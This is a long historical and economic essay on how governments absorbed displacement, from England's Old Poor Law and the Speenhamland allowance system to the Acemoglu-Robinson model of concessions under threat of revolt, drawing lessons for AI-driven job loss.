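# How states absorbed economic disruption, and what that implies for AI

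## The question, the cases and the basic terms

Economic displacement is the loss of work or earnings when a machine, a shift in trade or a reorganisation takes away a worker's task. Governments have faced it on a large scale many times since the late eighteenth century. They have responded with parish relief, compulsory insurance, wider voting rights and military force, and sometimes they have done nothing. Only some states kept their institutions intact, and historians and economists still disagree about how much the governments' responses affected the outcome.

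AI has revived the disagreement, and commentators draw opposite lessons from history. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and 5 percent expect it to create more, according to Kinder's *It’s Time to Build the Breakwater* (2026). Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds the past reassuring because technology has made lives better. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, expects anger about AI to reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that the means of supporting people without jobs already exist and that productive technology makes them easier to afford. Most of the difficulty is whether anyone will use them, which Bruenig's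 editor notes is a separate question.

Some of the more pessimistic arguments are about speed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Five speakers argue that disruption will happen faster than schools, retraining and welfare offices can respond, and one extends the argument to revolution and authoritarian control. This count of opinions shows which worries are common, but not which are right. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that unrest could start if, without redistribution or protected roles, people who know AI mainly through losing work to it organise against those who profit from it.

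*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses to AI and work that speakers mentioned, 55.2 percent concerned investment and adoption, 21.8 percent regulation, 20.6 percent training and 2.3 percent compensation for lost income. Politicians may well change their minds once constituents lose jobs, so these figures are better read as a starting point than as a forecast.

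Some workers can be displaced without total employment falling. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that an industrial robot reduces the labour needed for the tasks it takes over, but higher output may create other work. Whether that work makes up for the lost jobs depends on demand, exports, domestic suppliers and how fast production grows.

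Absorption means that a state gets through displacement without a lasting breakdown of order, whether through relief, insurance, political inclusion, new work or repression. The term does not imply approval, since a government that jails strike leaders and stays in power has also absorbed the shock. Absorption can also be unplanned. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019), a United Nations working paper, distinguishes active responses, which governments design for the purpose, from passive ones, which come from programmes already running. Its example of a passive response is US disability insurance, which became one of the most important supports for workers as factory employment declined, though nobody had designed it for that. A passive response needs an existing programme, and 3.8 billion people have no social protection at all,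 according to the *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* from the ILO, the UN's labour agency.

### Three meanings of "stable"

When someone claims that relief or insurance "stabilised" a country, they may mean that the programme lasted, that the government or regime survived, or that disorder fell. One can easily happen without the others. England's Old Poor Law, under which each parish taxed property to support its poor, lasted from 1601 to 1834, through the execution of one king and the flight of another. Yet food riots became more frequent during the eighteenth century, and in 1830 and 1831 farm labourers across the south rose in the Captain Swing riots. Parliament and the Crown survived those disturbances without much trouble, but the disturbances were part of the reason Parliament then replaced the programme.

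The first meaning needs dates of laws as evidence, the second changes of regime, and the third counts of riots or strikes. A fall in riots is ambiguous by itself, because people may stay at home either because they are well fed or because they are frightened.

### Four kinds of support

The US Social Security Administration's survey *Social Security Programs Throughout the World* distinguishes between social insurance, universal and means-tested programmes. Poor relief is related to means-tested assistance, but it is older and local, and differs enough to need its own row.

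| Kind | Who pays | Who qualifies | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor relief | Local property taxpayers | Destitute people who belong to the parish | Some help, in a form and amount that local officials settle |
| Social insurance | Workers and employers, through compulsory contributions, sometimes with a state subsidy | People with a sufficient record of covered work | A benefit as of right, usually linked to past earnings |
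| Means-tested assistance | Mostly general taxpayers | People whose income or wealth falls below a limit | An amount that officials decide case by case within the law |
| Universal benefit | Mostly general taxpayers | All residents or citizens in a category, such as the old | A flat sum as of right |

Collinge and Falcini's *Providing for the Poor* describes poor relief in East Hoathly, a Sussex village of about 400 people. In the mid-eighteenth century, the parish paid regular pensions to six or eight people, mainly old or infirm, and gave others food, clothing and fuel when they needed it. By 1803 it was permanently supporting 22 adults and 15 children from the local tax.

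Britain between the wars had both social insurance and means-tested assistance. A factory worker who lost a job in 1922 could draw unemployment insurance on the basis of past contributions. A farm labourer or a housemaid could not, because the scheme left out agriculture and domestic service. They had to ask the Poor Law authorities for help, as did factory workers whose benefit had run out. The economic historian George Boyer reports that the number on relief rose from 748,000 in 1914 to 1,449,000 in 1922. From 1934 a national Unemployment Assistance Board provided means-tested assistance in its modern form to unemployed people who fell outside insurance. A universal benefit, such as a flat pension for every resident over a certain age, makes none of these distinctions and goes to a retired banker and a retired housemaid alike.

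The gap in insurance matters for displacement generally. Insurance works best for people who had steady jobs before the shock, while a school-leaver who has never found work has no contributions or earnings.

### How the Old Poor Law worked

Parliament set out the basic system of poor relief in *An Act for the Relief of the Poor* of 1601. Every year around Easter, two or more justices of the peace (local magistrates) appointed the churchwardens and two to four "substantial" householders in each parish as overseers of the poor. The overseers taxed the occupiers of land, houses and coal mines. They used the money to support people too old, ill or disabled to work, bind poor children as apprentices, and buy flax, wool or iron for the unemployed to work on. Parishioners who refused to pay could lose their goods or go to jail, and people who refused the work could also be jailed. Where a parish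 was too poor to raise enough, the justices could tax its neighbours. The parents, grandparents and children of poor people had to support them if they could afford to.

This tax, the poor rate, eventually became a levy on the value of property. Tenants generally paid it rather than landlords, according to *The Poor Rate*, a page on a website about workhouse history.

Settlement in a parish was also normally the first condition for regular help. The Settlement Act of 1662 formalised the idea that everyone had one parish responsible for them, and allowed other parishes to send newcomers back if they seemed likely to need relief. People acquired a settlement by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or a year's employment. Boyer notes that parishes used removal selectively, mostly against single women, older workers and men with large families. From 1795 they could remove only people who applied for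 relief. *Vagrancy, poor relief and the parish* describes travellers and vagrants who very often went without regular help.

Charlesworth argues in *England's early 'Big Society'* that the settled poor had a right to relief. An applicant refused by the overseer could go to any magistrate free of charge, even at the magistrate's home or on the hunting field. If the magistrate ordered relief, the parish had to pay, and officials who disobeyed were personally liable. The poor rate had no real cap, so a parish could not refuse to pay for lack of funds. In Charlesworth's account, the reform of 1834 took away the applicant's power to get an order for payment.

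Steven King (2018), in *The ecology of poor relief*, is more doubtful that paupers had a right to relief. The 1601 Act never fixed who deserved help, how much or how often. Paupers could apply and appeal, but nobody knows how many appealed, and the word "rights" hardly appears in their surviving letters or in parish correspondence. According to London Lives, a digital archive on the eighteenth-century city, the historian Steve Hindle denies that the system created any enforceable right. Healey, in *Social Discipline and the Refusal of Poor Relief*, studied 182 petitions in which Lancashire townships asked to stop or cut someone's relief, and concludes that relief was a strong means of making people work.

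Part of this dispute is about which documents to trust. Charlesworth relies on the law reports, but many of those cases were between two parishes over which had to pay. They are good evidence that somebody had to pay, but much weaker evidence of what an individual could get from a stingy overseer. The safest reading is probably that a settled pauper had a strong claim to a hearing and a weaker claim to any particular sum, which was still more than most of Europe offered.

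Outdoor relief went to people in their own homes, as cash, rent, food, fuel or clothing. Indoor relief meant living in a workhouse, and most workhouses held between twenty and fifty people. From 1723 a parish could refuse relief to anyone who would not enter one, but few parishes applied this rule strictly. By Boyer's figures for 1803, about 1,041,000 people, or 11.4 percent of the population of England and Wales, received relief, and only 8 percent of them were in workhouses.

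### The cases

- **England, 1795 to 1834:** the years in which southern parishes topped up labourers' incomes, until Parliament replaced the Old Poor Law.
- **Germany, 1878 to 1890:** Otto von Bismarck's government banned socialist organisations and set up compulsory workers' insurance in the same period.
- **Europe after 1917:** governments widened social rights after the Russian Revolution, and scholars argue over how far fear drove them.
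- **The 1930s:** mass unemployment, which some governments met with cuts and others with new programmes.
- **Recent trade and AI shocks:** factory closures under import competition, and now the first job losses that people attribute to AI.

### Why relief is hard to judge

In 1802–03 about 23 percent of people in Sussex received poor relief, against 7 percent in Lancashire. Most economic historians think poverty led to the higher relief spending, not the reverse, because wages had fallen in the grain-growing south and more people there needed help. King has argued instead that north and south had different attitudes to welfare. Relief also followed hardship over time. Magistrates usually introduced allowance scales, such as the bread scale of 1795, when food prices were high and dropped them when prices fell. So relief and hardship tend to occur together, whatever effect relief has on hardship.

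This selection problem is worse for unrest, because officials often gave relief where they expected trouble. Greif and Iyigun (2013) studied relief and riots in 39 English counties in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* and point out that spending rose with harvest failures and the likelihood of food riots. Simply comparing places with more and less relief would therefore understate any calming effect. The bias can also run the other way, because relief that starts at the peak of a crisis may get the credit for a calm that the next good harvest would have brought anyway.

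Researchers have two common ways around this. The first, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose one county raises relief and its riots fall from ten a year to six, while a neighbour leaves relief alone and its riots fall from eight to seven. Riots fell by four in the first county and by one in the second, so the estimated effect of relief is three fewer riots a year. The first county can start out more riotous, but the method assumes that riots in both counties would have changed by the same amount if relief had not been raised. If magistrates in the first county raised relief because they had heard that trouble was coming, that assumption fails and the estimate is unreliable.

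An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes relief but can affect riots only through relief. The researcher uses it to predict each county's relief, then checks whether counties with more predicted relief had fewer riots. The prediction leaves out whatever officials did in response to local tension. Greif and Iyigun used two such factors: each county's population loss around the fourteenth-century Black Death, and its amount of usable land. For the method to work, both had to influence later spending on the poor and have no other connection to food riots.

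Greif and Iyigun could test the first requirement, and they concede that their instruments are "not particularly strong". The second always rests partly on argument, and here it is open to doubt. Land grows food and provides work, so it could plausibly affect food riots directly. In their estimates, counties with more usable land had more riots even after allowing for the level of relief. That pattern can arise for other reasons, so it doesn't invalidate the method, but it is a reason to put less weight on this check.

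## Why governments concede: models and rival explanations

Greif and Iyigun's estimates cover the effects of relief once parishes were paying for it, but they don't explain why people with power and property agree to pay. The best-known explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson for "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024).

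In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that small, wealthy electorates in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who were likely to tax them, because the wealthy feared revolution and the poor would not have believed any other promise of future help. The argument also applies to relief and insurance, because a government can go back on those too.

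### How the model works

The model has two groups, a rich elite that holds all political power and a poor majority. At the start of each period, everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. Most of the time they may be too scattered or badly organised, but an event such as a lost war or a slump occasionally gives them an opening, with probability q in any period. The elite then decide whether to extend the vote and, if they don't, how much income to hand over. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt.

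Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds, permanently destroys part of the economy, and leaves the elite with nothing. The elite will therefore pay a lot to prevent one. But they can transfer only so much, because if taxes go too high, people move their capital into activities that the state can't tax.

The elite face a commitment problem because they can't bind themselves to keep paying the poor after the threat of revolt has passed. The poor know the elite will then have no reason to pay, so they don't believe promises of future help. They may therefore revolt even when the elite are offering as much as they can, because they expect the payments to stop and don't know when they will next have a chance to revolt.

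### A worked example

Suppose the economy produces 100 each period, of which the poor get 40 and the elite 60. A revolt would destroy 40 of the 100 and leave the poor with the other 60 in every period. An elite under threat can transfer at most 30. Everyone values a given income next period at 0.9 times the same income now, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. Revolt is therefore worth 600 to the poor, and carrying on without any transfer is worth 400. A single transfer of 30 raises that to 430, which is too little to prevent a revolt.

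Suppose the elite pay 30 whenever there is a threat, and nothing otherwise. If there is a threat today, the poor get 70 today. In each later period they get 40, plus another 30 with probability q. The later periods together count as much as 9 periods today, so the arrangement is worth 70 + 9 × (40 + 30q), or 430 + 270q, to the poor.

| Chance of a threat in any period (q) | Value of handouts to the poor | Do they prevent a revolt worth 600? |
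|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 457 | No |
| 0.4 | 538 | No |
| 0.63 | 600 | Only just |
| 0.9 | 673 | Yes |

Handouts work only if q is at least about 0.63, which means a threat in nearly two periods out of three. A movement that is always dangerous can be bought off with handouts because it knows the elite will have to keep paying, but one that gets a single good chance in a generation has to take something more permanent, such as the vote, while it can. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

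The vote solves the commitment problem because the poor are the majority and will vote for the full transfer of 30 in every period. That gives them 70 a period, worth 700. It costs the elite 300, while handouts just large enough to prevent a revolt cost them 200, so the elite prefer handouts whenever the poor will accept them.

Whatever the value of q, a permanent transfer of 20 gives the poor 60 in every period, which matches what they would get from revolt. It is smaller than the emergency handout but works where the handout fails, because it does not depend on whether the poor can threaten revolt again next year. This is the main theoretical argument for lasting institutions over emergency relief. A grant that starts with the riots will probably stop soon after them, and people who expect this will value it less.

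A parliament that passes a pension can also repeal it, so the transfer is permanent only if something makes repeal difficult, such as recipients who vote or contributors who feel they have earned their benefit. Acemoglu and Robinson remark that most countries find social security harder to cut than other redistributive programmes, and ask whether this was part of the reason for creating it. The Old Poor Law was somewhat durable, since it ran in calm years as well as riotous ones, but the temporary bread scales were not.

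Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Reforming to Survive* found the same difference in Norway after the Russian Revolution. When the fear of revolution faded in 1923–24, reforms that the government had already enacted survived, while those it had only promised never happened.

Displacement makes the problem harder. Suppose machines cut the poor's income from 40 to 35 while revolt would still give them 60. Handouts would then work only if q were at least about 0.81, and the permanent transfer would have to rise to 25.

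### Two complications

The threshold of 0.63 depends on the rather strange assumption that the poor ignore whether the elite kept their past promises. Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption in an appendix. There, the poor remember, and if payments stop in a quiet period, they will accept nothing less than the vote at the next threat. This gives the elite a reason to keep paying something in quiet periods. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the threshold then falls but does not disappear. With the numbers above, it falls to about 0.18.

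Unions and parties are good at remembering broken promises, so people in countries that have them may get lasting help without constitutional change. People who lose their jobs one at a time and never meet are closer to the version of the model without memory.

The other complication is that Acemoglu and Robinson's original result contained a mistake. They had concluded that whenever handouts were not enough, the elite would extend the vote and there would be no revolution. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects this, and the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026) explain the current version. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, they may be willing to wait for it, which tempts the elite to delay. The elite then extend the vote only some of the time, and some threats end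 in revolution.

In the example, this happens when q is between roughly 0.15 and 0.63. Below that range, the poor would have to wait too long, so the elite must give them the vote at once. The range covers about half of all possible values of q, so the corrected model gives much less reason to think that rulers will reform in time.

### Why not simply repress?

An elite that can jail or shoot its opponents may not need to concede anything. Acemoglu's lectures add this option, assuming that repression always works but costs a share of income each time. The elite choose it when it costs less than the alternatives.

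In the example, if repression costs the elite c in every period with a threat, its total cost from today is c × (1 + 9q), against 200 for the permanent transfer. When threats come in one period out of ten, repression is cheaper as long as c is below about 105. The elite's entire income is 60 a period, so they would rather spend all of it on soldiers than concede. When threats come in nine periods out of ten, repression is cheaper only if c is below about 22. Repression therefore costs the least in total when threats are rare, which is also when promises of handouts are hard to believe.

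I think this is the most serious objection to the idea that fear produces welfare states.

 

The idea still holds because repression can fail. The elite's future income is worth 600, so if the threat arises only once, a one-in-three chance that the soldiers refuse to fire costs the elite as much as the permanent transfer. Rulers have good reason to worry about this if they depend on conscripts, and less if they can repress with fewer people, perhaps with the help of AI.

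In the model in Acemoglu's lectures, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, the poor have too little to gain from revolt to threaten one. As inequality rises, voters in a democracy would choose higher taxes, so the elite have more to lose from democracy and are more willing to repress.

In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) model how a small concession can provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. Some governments in the model can repress at no cost, some can repress at a cost, and some can't repress at all. If the poor knew which kind they faced, they would accept a limited concession from the second kind. But they can't tell, and a government too weak to repress might make the same offer. If they suspect weakness, they may revolt. Governments that foresee this may choose either repression or full democracy instead.

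Acemoglu and Robinson argue that concessions can reveal weakness and encourage further unrest. They take the idea from Machiavelli and from Tocqueville, who thought Louis XVI had made this mistake by calling the Estates-General in 1789. They point out that a limited concession could just as well be a welfare state that is hard to reverse. On this argument, relief that visibly follows a riot could encourage another, whereas relief already in place would not show whether the government is weak.

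Governments often repress and concede at the same time, which a model in which rulers choose one or the other misses. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* points out that all major British towns founded professional police forces within a few years of the 1832 Reform Act, which widened the vote. The police were the largest new civil expense the towns had ever taken on, and redistribution did not begin for decades. Rasmussen and Knutsen describe Norwegian elites using force against revolutionaries while making concessions to strengthen moderates in the labour movement.

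### How well the model fits

Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known evidence is a remark by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 Act, that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that they misquoted and misdated it. Grey made the remark in November 1830, before there was a bill. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, such as votes for all men, rather than an uprising. The context supports this reading, but Grey also spoke of the "safety of the country" in the same speech, so he probably had some concern about disorder.

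Parliament's votes are better evidence than one speech. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and public support were important influences, and some members' counties stood to gain seats. Violent unrest had some influence in towns but not in the countryside. Because the majority was a single vote, even a small influence could have decided the result, but fear was clearly not the only motive.

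The 1832 Act fits the model poorly. It raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in their basic model, extending the vote does not work as a commitment if the poor remain a minority of voters, though they say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. The 1867 Act fits better because it followed riots in Hyde Park and made workers the majority in every urban constituency.

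Imperial Russia offers a sharper test of the model's strangest prediction, that more frequent unrest leads to less representation. In 1864 the government created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care, and it fixed the peasants' share of seats in each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares these shares with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863, using the history of serfdom and religious divisions as instrumental variables. Peasants got a smaller share of seats in districts with more frequent unrest, which most other theories do not predict.

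But the same study casts doubt on the model's explanation. If frequent unrest makes promises of handouts credible, it should have won peasants more schooling in places without a zemstvo, where they had no seats to rely on. Dower and colleagues instead found a more negative relationship between unrest and schooling in those places. The pattern of concessions therefore fits the model, but it may have a different cause.

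How voters used their power is also less clear than the model implies. Acemoglu reports in his lectures that democracies raise more tax, but that their effect on inequality is much smaller or nonexistent. He says that some of the evidence linking unrest to institutional change fits and that "much remains to be done".

### Rival explanations

The sociologists Walter Korpi and Gøsta Esping-Andersen argue that workers gain social rights by building unions and reformist parties that can bargain and win elections. Under the threat model, a labour party that has renounced revolution should gain little, whereas on Korpi's account it should gain a great deal once it governs, even if nobody fears an uprising. Scholars usually explain Norway's welfare expansion from the 1930s in Korpi's terms. Both accounts could be right at different stages, if elites extend the vote because they fear revolt and workers'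 organisation then determines how people use it.

Employers may have wanted insurance because it served their own interests. The political scientists Peter Swenson and Isabela Mares argue that compulsory schemes can spread the cost of accidents and stop cheaper rivals from undercutting firms that already provide benefits. If so, employers in dangerous trades should be keener to pool their risks than those in safe ones, and support should appear even in quiet years. The threat model implies that employers resist until they are scared. Employers' statements during a scare can't distinguish between the two explanations, because employers would have supported reform then under either one.

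A third kind of explanation emphasises officials and state-building. Horn and Kevins argue in *Problem Pressure and Social Policy Innovation* that Germany adopted social insurance because rapid industrialisation had overwhelmed the existing local insurance funds while the new empire was still fragile. Bismarck, most parties, unions and business associations disagreed about the design but agreed that something had to replace the funds. This account predicts reform when an old system breaks down, with support from across the classes, whereas the threat model predicts reform when opponents become dangerous, with reluctance among those who have to pay. The two can be hard to separate, since Horn and Kevins also think that the empire's survival was at stake.

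War is another possible explanation for concessions. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass conscription made it harder to defend taxing the rich lightly, and taxes on the rich rose. Herbert Obinger and colleagues link the growth of social spending to the mobilisation and destruction of the world wars. On this view, spending should rise most in the countries that mobilised most, even those with no serious revolutionary movement, and neutral countries should lag behind. The threat model predicts that a neutral country with a revolutionary labour movement will also make concessions. Rasmussen and Knutsen chose Norway partly for this reason, although it did mobilise a guard to protect its neutrality.

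Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) offers the broadest explanation. Polanyi described a "double movement", in which the spread of markets in labour, land and money provokes a countermovement to protect people from them. Landowners and businesses can join it as well as workers. If he was right, protection should follow disruption even where the poor pose no threat, and it should include tariffs and banking rules as well as help for the poor. The idea is hard to test because it doesn't specify how soon the countermovement should come or who should lead it.

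All of these explanations treat reform as deliberate. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman 2020) argues that rulers have often brought about democracy through their own errors. If that is common, surviving records of rulers' plans should often look nothing like the outcome, and some rulers should have made concessions that lost them power a better-informed ruler would have kept.

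## Speenhamland as contemporaries described it

The English allowance system that people still cite against income support came out of a meeting that magistrates had called to set wages. In April 1795 the MP Charles Dundas told the Berkshire justices that labourers on a shilling a day had to ask their parish for help to feed their families. The justices invited the county's magistrates to the Pelican Inn at Speenhamland, near Newbury, to fix wages under old statutes. Eighteen men, seven of them clergymen, met on 6 May and decided not to do so. They urged farmers to pay more, and agreed to top up poor families' incomes from the poor rate according to the price of bread.

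The Victorian Web, an educational site, explains that bread was expensive because harvests had been poor and the war with France, which Britain had entered in 1793, made food harder to import. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says families had also lost income from spinning, which had paid well around Reading in 1793 but soon became scarcer and worse paid. The French had executed their king two years before the magistrates met, and *From Public Charity to Putting the Poor to Work* (Rodriguez 2014) argues that the magistrates also wanted to keep food riots from turning political. That would fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but the resolution mentions neither riots nor France, and no record of the discussion survives, so this motive is a plausible inference from the timing.

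The idea was not new. The Berkshire Record Office's *The Speenhamland System 1795* (2011) reports that Oxfordshire's magistrates had resolved in January that a couple with one or two small children needed at least 7 shillings a week, and that many English counties had something similar. Parliament never made the Speenhamland system national law.

In November 1795, day labourers from three Norfolk parishes met in Heacham church and resolved that wages should follow the price of wheat. They called selling them cheap flour at the parish's expense "an indecent insult". Samuel Whitbread MP introduced a bill to let magistrates fix minimum wages, but it failed after the prime minister, William Pitt, spoke against it in February 1796.

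### What the scale paid

A shilling (s) was twelve pence (d). When a gallon loaf, weighing 8 lb 11 oz, cost 1s, the resolution allowed a man 3s a week for himself and 1s 6d each for his wife and other family members. When the loaf cost 1s 4d, he got 4s for himself and 1s 10d for each of the others. Every extra penny on the price of the loaf added 3d for the man and 1d for each of the others.

A couple with two children were therefore due 7s 6d (3s plus three times 1s 6d) when the loaf cost 1s, and 9s 6d (4s plus three times 1s 10d) when it cost 1s 4d. The first sum bought seven and a half loaves and the second just over seven, so the scale did not quite keep up with the price of bread.

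These sums included whatever the family earned, and the parish paid only the difference.

| Family's weekly earnings | Allowance, loaf at 1s | Total income | Allowance, loaf at 1s 4d | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6s | 1s 6d | 7s 6d | 3s 6d | 9s 6d |
| 7s | 6d | 7s 6d | 2s 6d | 9s 6d |
| 8s | None | 8s | 1s 6d | 9s 6d |
| 9s | None | 9s | 6d | 9s 6d |

When the loaf cost 1s 4d, a family that raised its earnings from 6s to 9s still had 9s 6d to live on, because its allowance fell by a shilling for each extra shilling it earned. Likewise, if a farmer cut a man's pay from 9s to 6s, the family lost nothing, because the parish made up the 3s. Almost all the later arguments about Speenhamland rest on one of these two facts.

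The resolution's terms limited help to "poor and industrious" men who tried to support themselves, so a man who turned down work had no claim to it. The effect of this condition depended on how closely the local justices checked.

### The Royal Commission's inquiry

In February 1832, soon after the Captain Swing riots, the government appointed a Royal Commission to investigate the poor laws. The economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick wrote most of its report, *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*. According to the report, the Commission sent rural parishes a questionnaire that eventually had 53 questions, and sent towns a separate one. It also sent out unpaid Assistant Commissioners, few of whom had started before the middle of August 1832, with orders to report by the end of November. According to the Peel Web, a teaching site on the period, 26 Assistant Commissioners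 visited about 3,000 places.

Bagshaw reports in *The 1832 Poor Law Commission's Answers to Rural Queries* that about 10 percent of parishes, with about a fifth of the population, answered the rural questionnaire. Most respondents were clergymen, farmers, overseers or others with a position in the parish. A labourer answered for only one parish, Waterbeach in Cambridgeshire. The Assistant Commissioners also spoke mainly to officials. One of them, Okeden, told the Commission in *Operation of the Poor Laws* that in western Oxfordshire he had always attended the magistrates' sessions or called a meeting of magistrates and overseers.

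Senior and Chadwick thought that perhaps half the returns were worthless, but they printed all of them in an appendix because they did not want the responsibility of choosing. The report itself is selective, quoting page after page of striking cases. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) criticises the Commissioners for hardly analysing their data.

The report's main charges were these:

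- **Idleness:** a man whose income depended on the size of his family had no reason to work well. In Essex, Senior and Chadwick found a scale that gave a family with four children 11s 6d. A good worker earned 10s and got 1s 6d from the parish, while a poor one earned 8s and got 3s 6d. At Eastbourne, four young men drawing 12s to 14s a week from the parish refused threshing at 2s 6d a day, which would have paid 15s for a six-day week.
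- **Births:** extra money for each child, and farmers' preference for hiring married men, encouraged early marriage. An overseer at Nuneaton described a lad who had married the day before and expected the parish to house him.
- **Wages:** farmers paid less because the parish made up the rest, and workers without children suffered most. In some places farmers refused to hire a man with savings until he had spent them, since he could not yet claim relief.
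- **Ruin of property:** in the village of Cholesbury, Buckinghamshire, the poor rate rose from about £99 in 1816 to a rate of £367 a year in 1832, when farmers gave up their land and collection stopped.

Cholesbury became notorious, but Senior and Chadwick admit that they had no other case of an abandoned parish. It had 139 inhabitants.

### What the witnesses could know

Senior and Chadwick defended their evidence by its size, arguing that with thousands of witnesses, individual mistakes and prejudices would tend to cancel out. Mistakes that differ from one witness to the next do tend to cancel out, but adding witnesses doesn't correct a shared bias when most of them pay the same tax and think it too high.

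The commissioners also had a better argument, based on differences between districts. They had asked whether labourers were better or worse workers than before, and knew that older people tend to run down the present. But the answers varied by district. Respondents said that labourers were as good as ever where the commissioners judged that the parish ran relief well, and that they had become lazy and hostile where it paid allowances. This comparison is weak evidence, because respondents who disliked allowances were likely to blame them for bad workers, and parishes paid more allowances where work was scarce, which could by itself have made labourers resentful.

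Witnesses could also disagree about plain facts in their own village. Bagshaw relates that at Goudhurst in Kent, the churchwarden and the overseer said a labourer's family could "barely" live on its earnings, while a third respondent, Giles Miller, said labourers almost universally ate meat and bread. Miller added that nobody in Goudhurst used the word "scale", though every pauper knew exactly what he was entitled to. So an official who truthfully answered that the parish had no scale could have been badly misleading.

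The testimony is much stronger on what parishes did. A vestry (parish meeting) at Edgefield resolved in April 1833 to cut able-bodied men's wages to 4s a week, with 1s for each wife and each child, and a signed resolution doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the poor. Answers to numerical questions are also fairly reliable. In *Regional agricultural wage variations in early nineteenth-century England*, Lyle used 879 parishes' answers about weekly wages to map pay across the country, and argues that individual errors matter less with so many answers. Farmers' admissions deserve some weight because they were unflattering. For example, several respondents objected that ending allowances would force farmers to pay single men as much as married ones.

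Ratepayers and clergymen could not know why a labourer had married or whether he would have found work without relief. Clergymen were not neutral about farmers either, since many paid poor rates on their tithe income and so bore part of the cost when farmers shifted wages on to the parish.

After many pages of evidence from what Senior and Chadwick call "the higher orders of society", the report quotes a few labourers. An Assistant Commissioner questioned some of them in front of a landowner and a farmer, and several had never drawn relief. They backed up parts of the official story. One of them, Stanton, had often heard men say they would be better off with a family. But their anger was mostly at employers. Thomas Bayce said that farmers kept wages down through the roundsmen system, under which the parish sent unemployed men round the farms and paid part of their wages. Charles James described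 a farmer who dismissed all his men and took them back from the parish the same week at half the pay.

Testimony from recipients would have helped explain their motives and treatment, but it would not have established how relief affected wages. James knew that his neighbours' wages had halved, but he could not know what they would have earned that winter without parish relief.

### The new law

Senior and Chadwick proposed to keep relief but limit it to the indigent, people who couldn't work or couldn't earn a living by working. They distinguished indigence from poverty, the state of someone who has to work to get a bare living. The first condition of relief, in the passage reprinted on The Peel Web's *Principles of a sound system of Poor Relief*, was that a pauper's situation must not be as "eligible", meaning as desirable, as that of the lowest-paid independent labourer. This became known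 as "less eligibility".

The workhouse was the means of applying it. Overseers could not reliably tell who was destitute, so the workhouse test left the decision to the applicant, on the theory that only people with no alternative would go in.

Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act within months. According to UK Parliament, the Act set up a central Poor Law Commission with inspectors and replaced parish administration with about 600 elected boards of guardians, each with its own workhouse. Able-bodied people were no longer to receive relief at home.

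The workhouse test removed the problem of the lost shilling, because nobody could draw wages and relief together. But a family only 6d short of what it needed had to give up its home to get any help. Many boards never fully applied the rule. The Victorian Web describes a storm of protest when the central authority tried to tighten it in 1852, and outdoor relief continued in many areas.

The Commissioners also predicted that once allowances ended, labourers would work harder, farms would earn more, and farmers would then raise wages, according to The Victorian Web's extract from the report. Wages could instead have stayed low, and families would simply have lost the allowance.

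### Malthus, Marx and Polanyi

The economist Thomas Malthus had supplied much of the Commission's theory in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that hunger and the cost of children pushed the poor to work and to marry late. In his view, relief removed both pressures, so couples married earlier, population outgrew the food supply, and the poor ended up worse off. This is the classic form of the perversity thesis, the claim that helping the poor makes them poorer by weakening work, thrift or wages. The thesis hardly depends on the exact rules of relief. Block and Somers point out that Malthus's followers lumped together different schemes, such as bread scales, child allowances and winter unemployment pay, though a man who gets relief only when farms have no work loses no wages by taking it.

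Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels agreed that the system had made labourers poorer but blamed the farmers. If ten farmers shared a parish's poor rate equally and one of them cut a man's pay by a shilling, the parish would make up the shilling, and the farmer would pay just over a penny of it and keep nearly 11d. If he paid the whole rate himself, he would gain nothing. Senior and Chadwick describe the same mechanism and name tithe-owners and tradesmen among those who paid for it, so they differ from Marx partly in emphasis. In the Malthusian account the labourer turns down work, while in the Marxist one he works a full week for less.

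Block and Somers doubt that farmers could cut wages at will, because a farmer who did so would risk losing his best workers to another farm within walking distance, and small ratepayers had no reason to subsidise large employers. This seems right for years when farms were short of workers, but it is less convincing for a southern parish in the 1820s with men out of work. Bayce also said that a man working outside his own parish would often accept too little to live on, for fear of being sent home.

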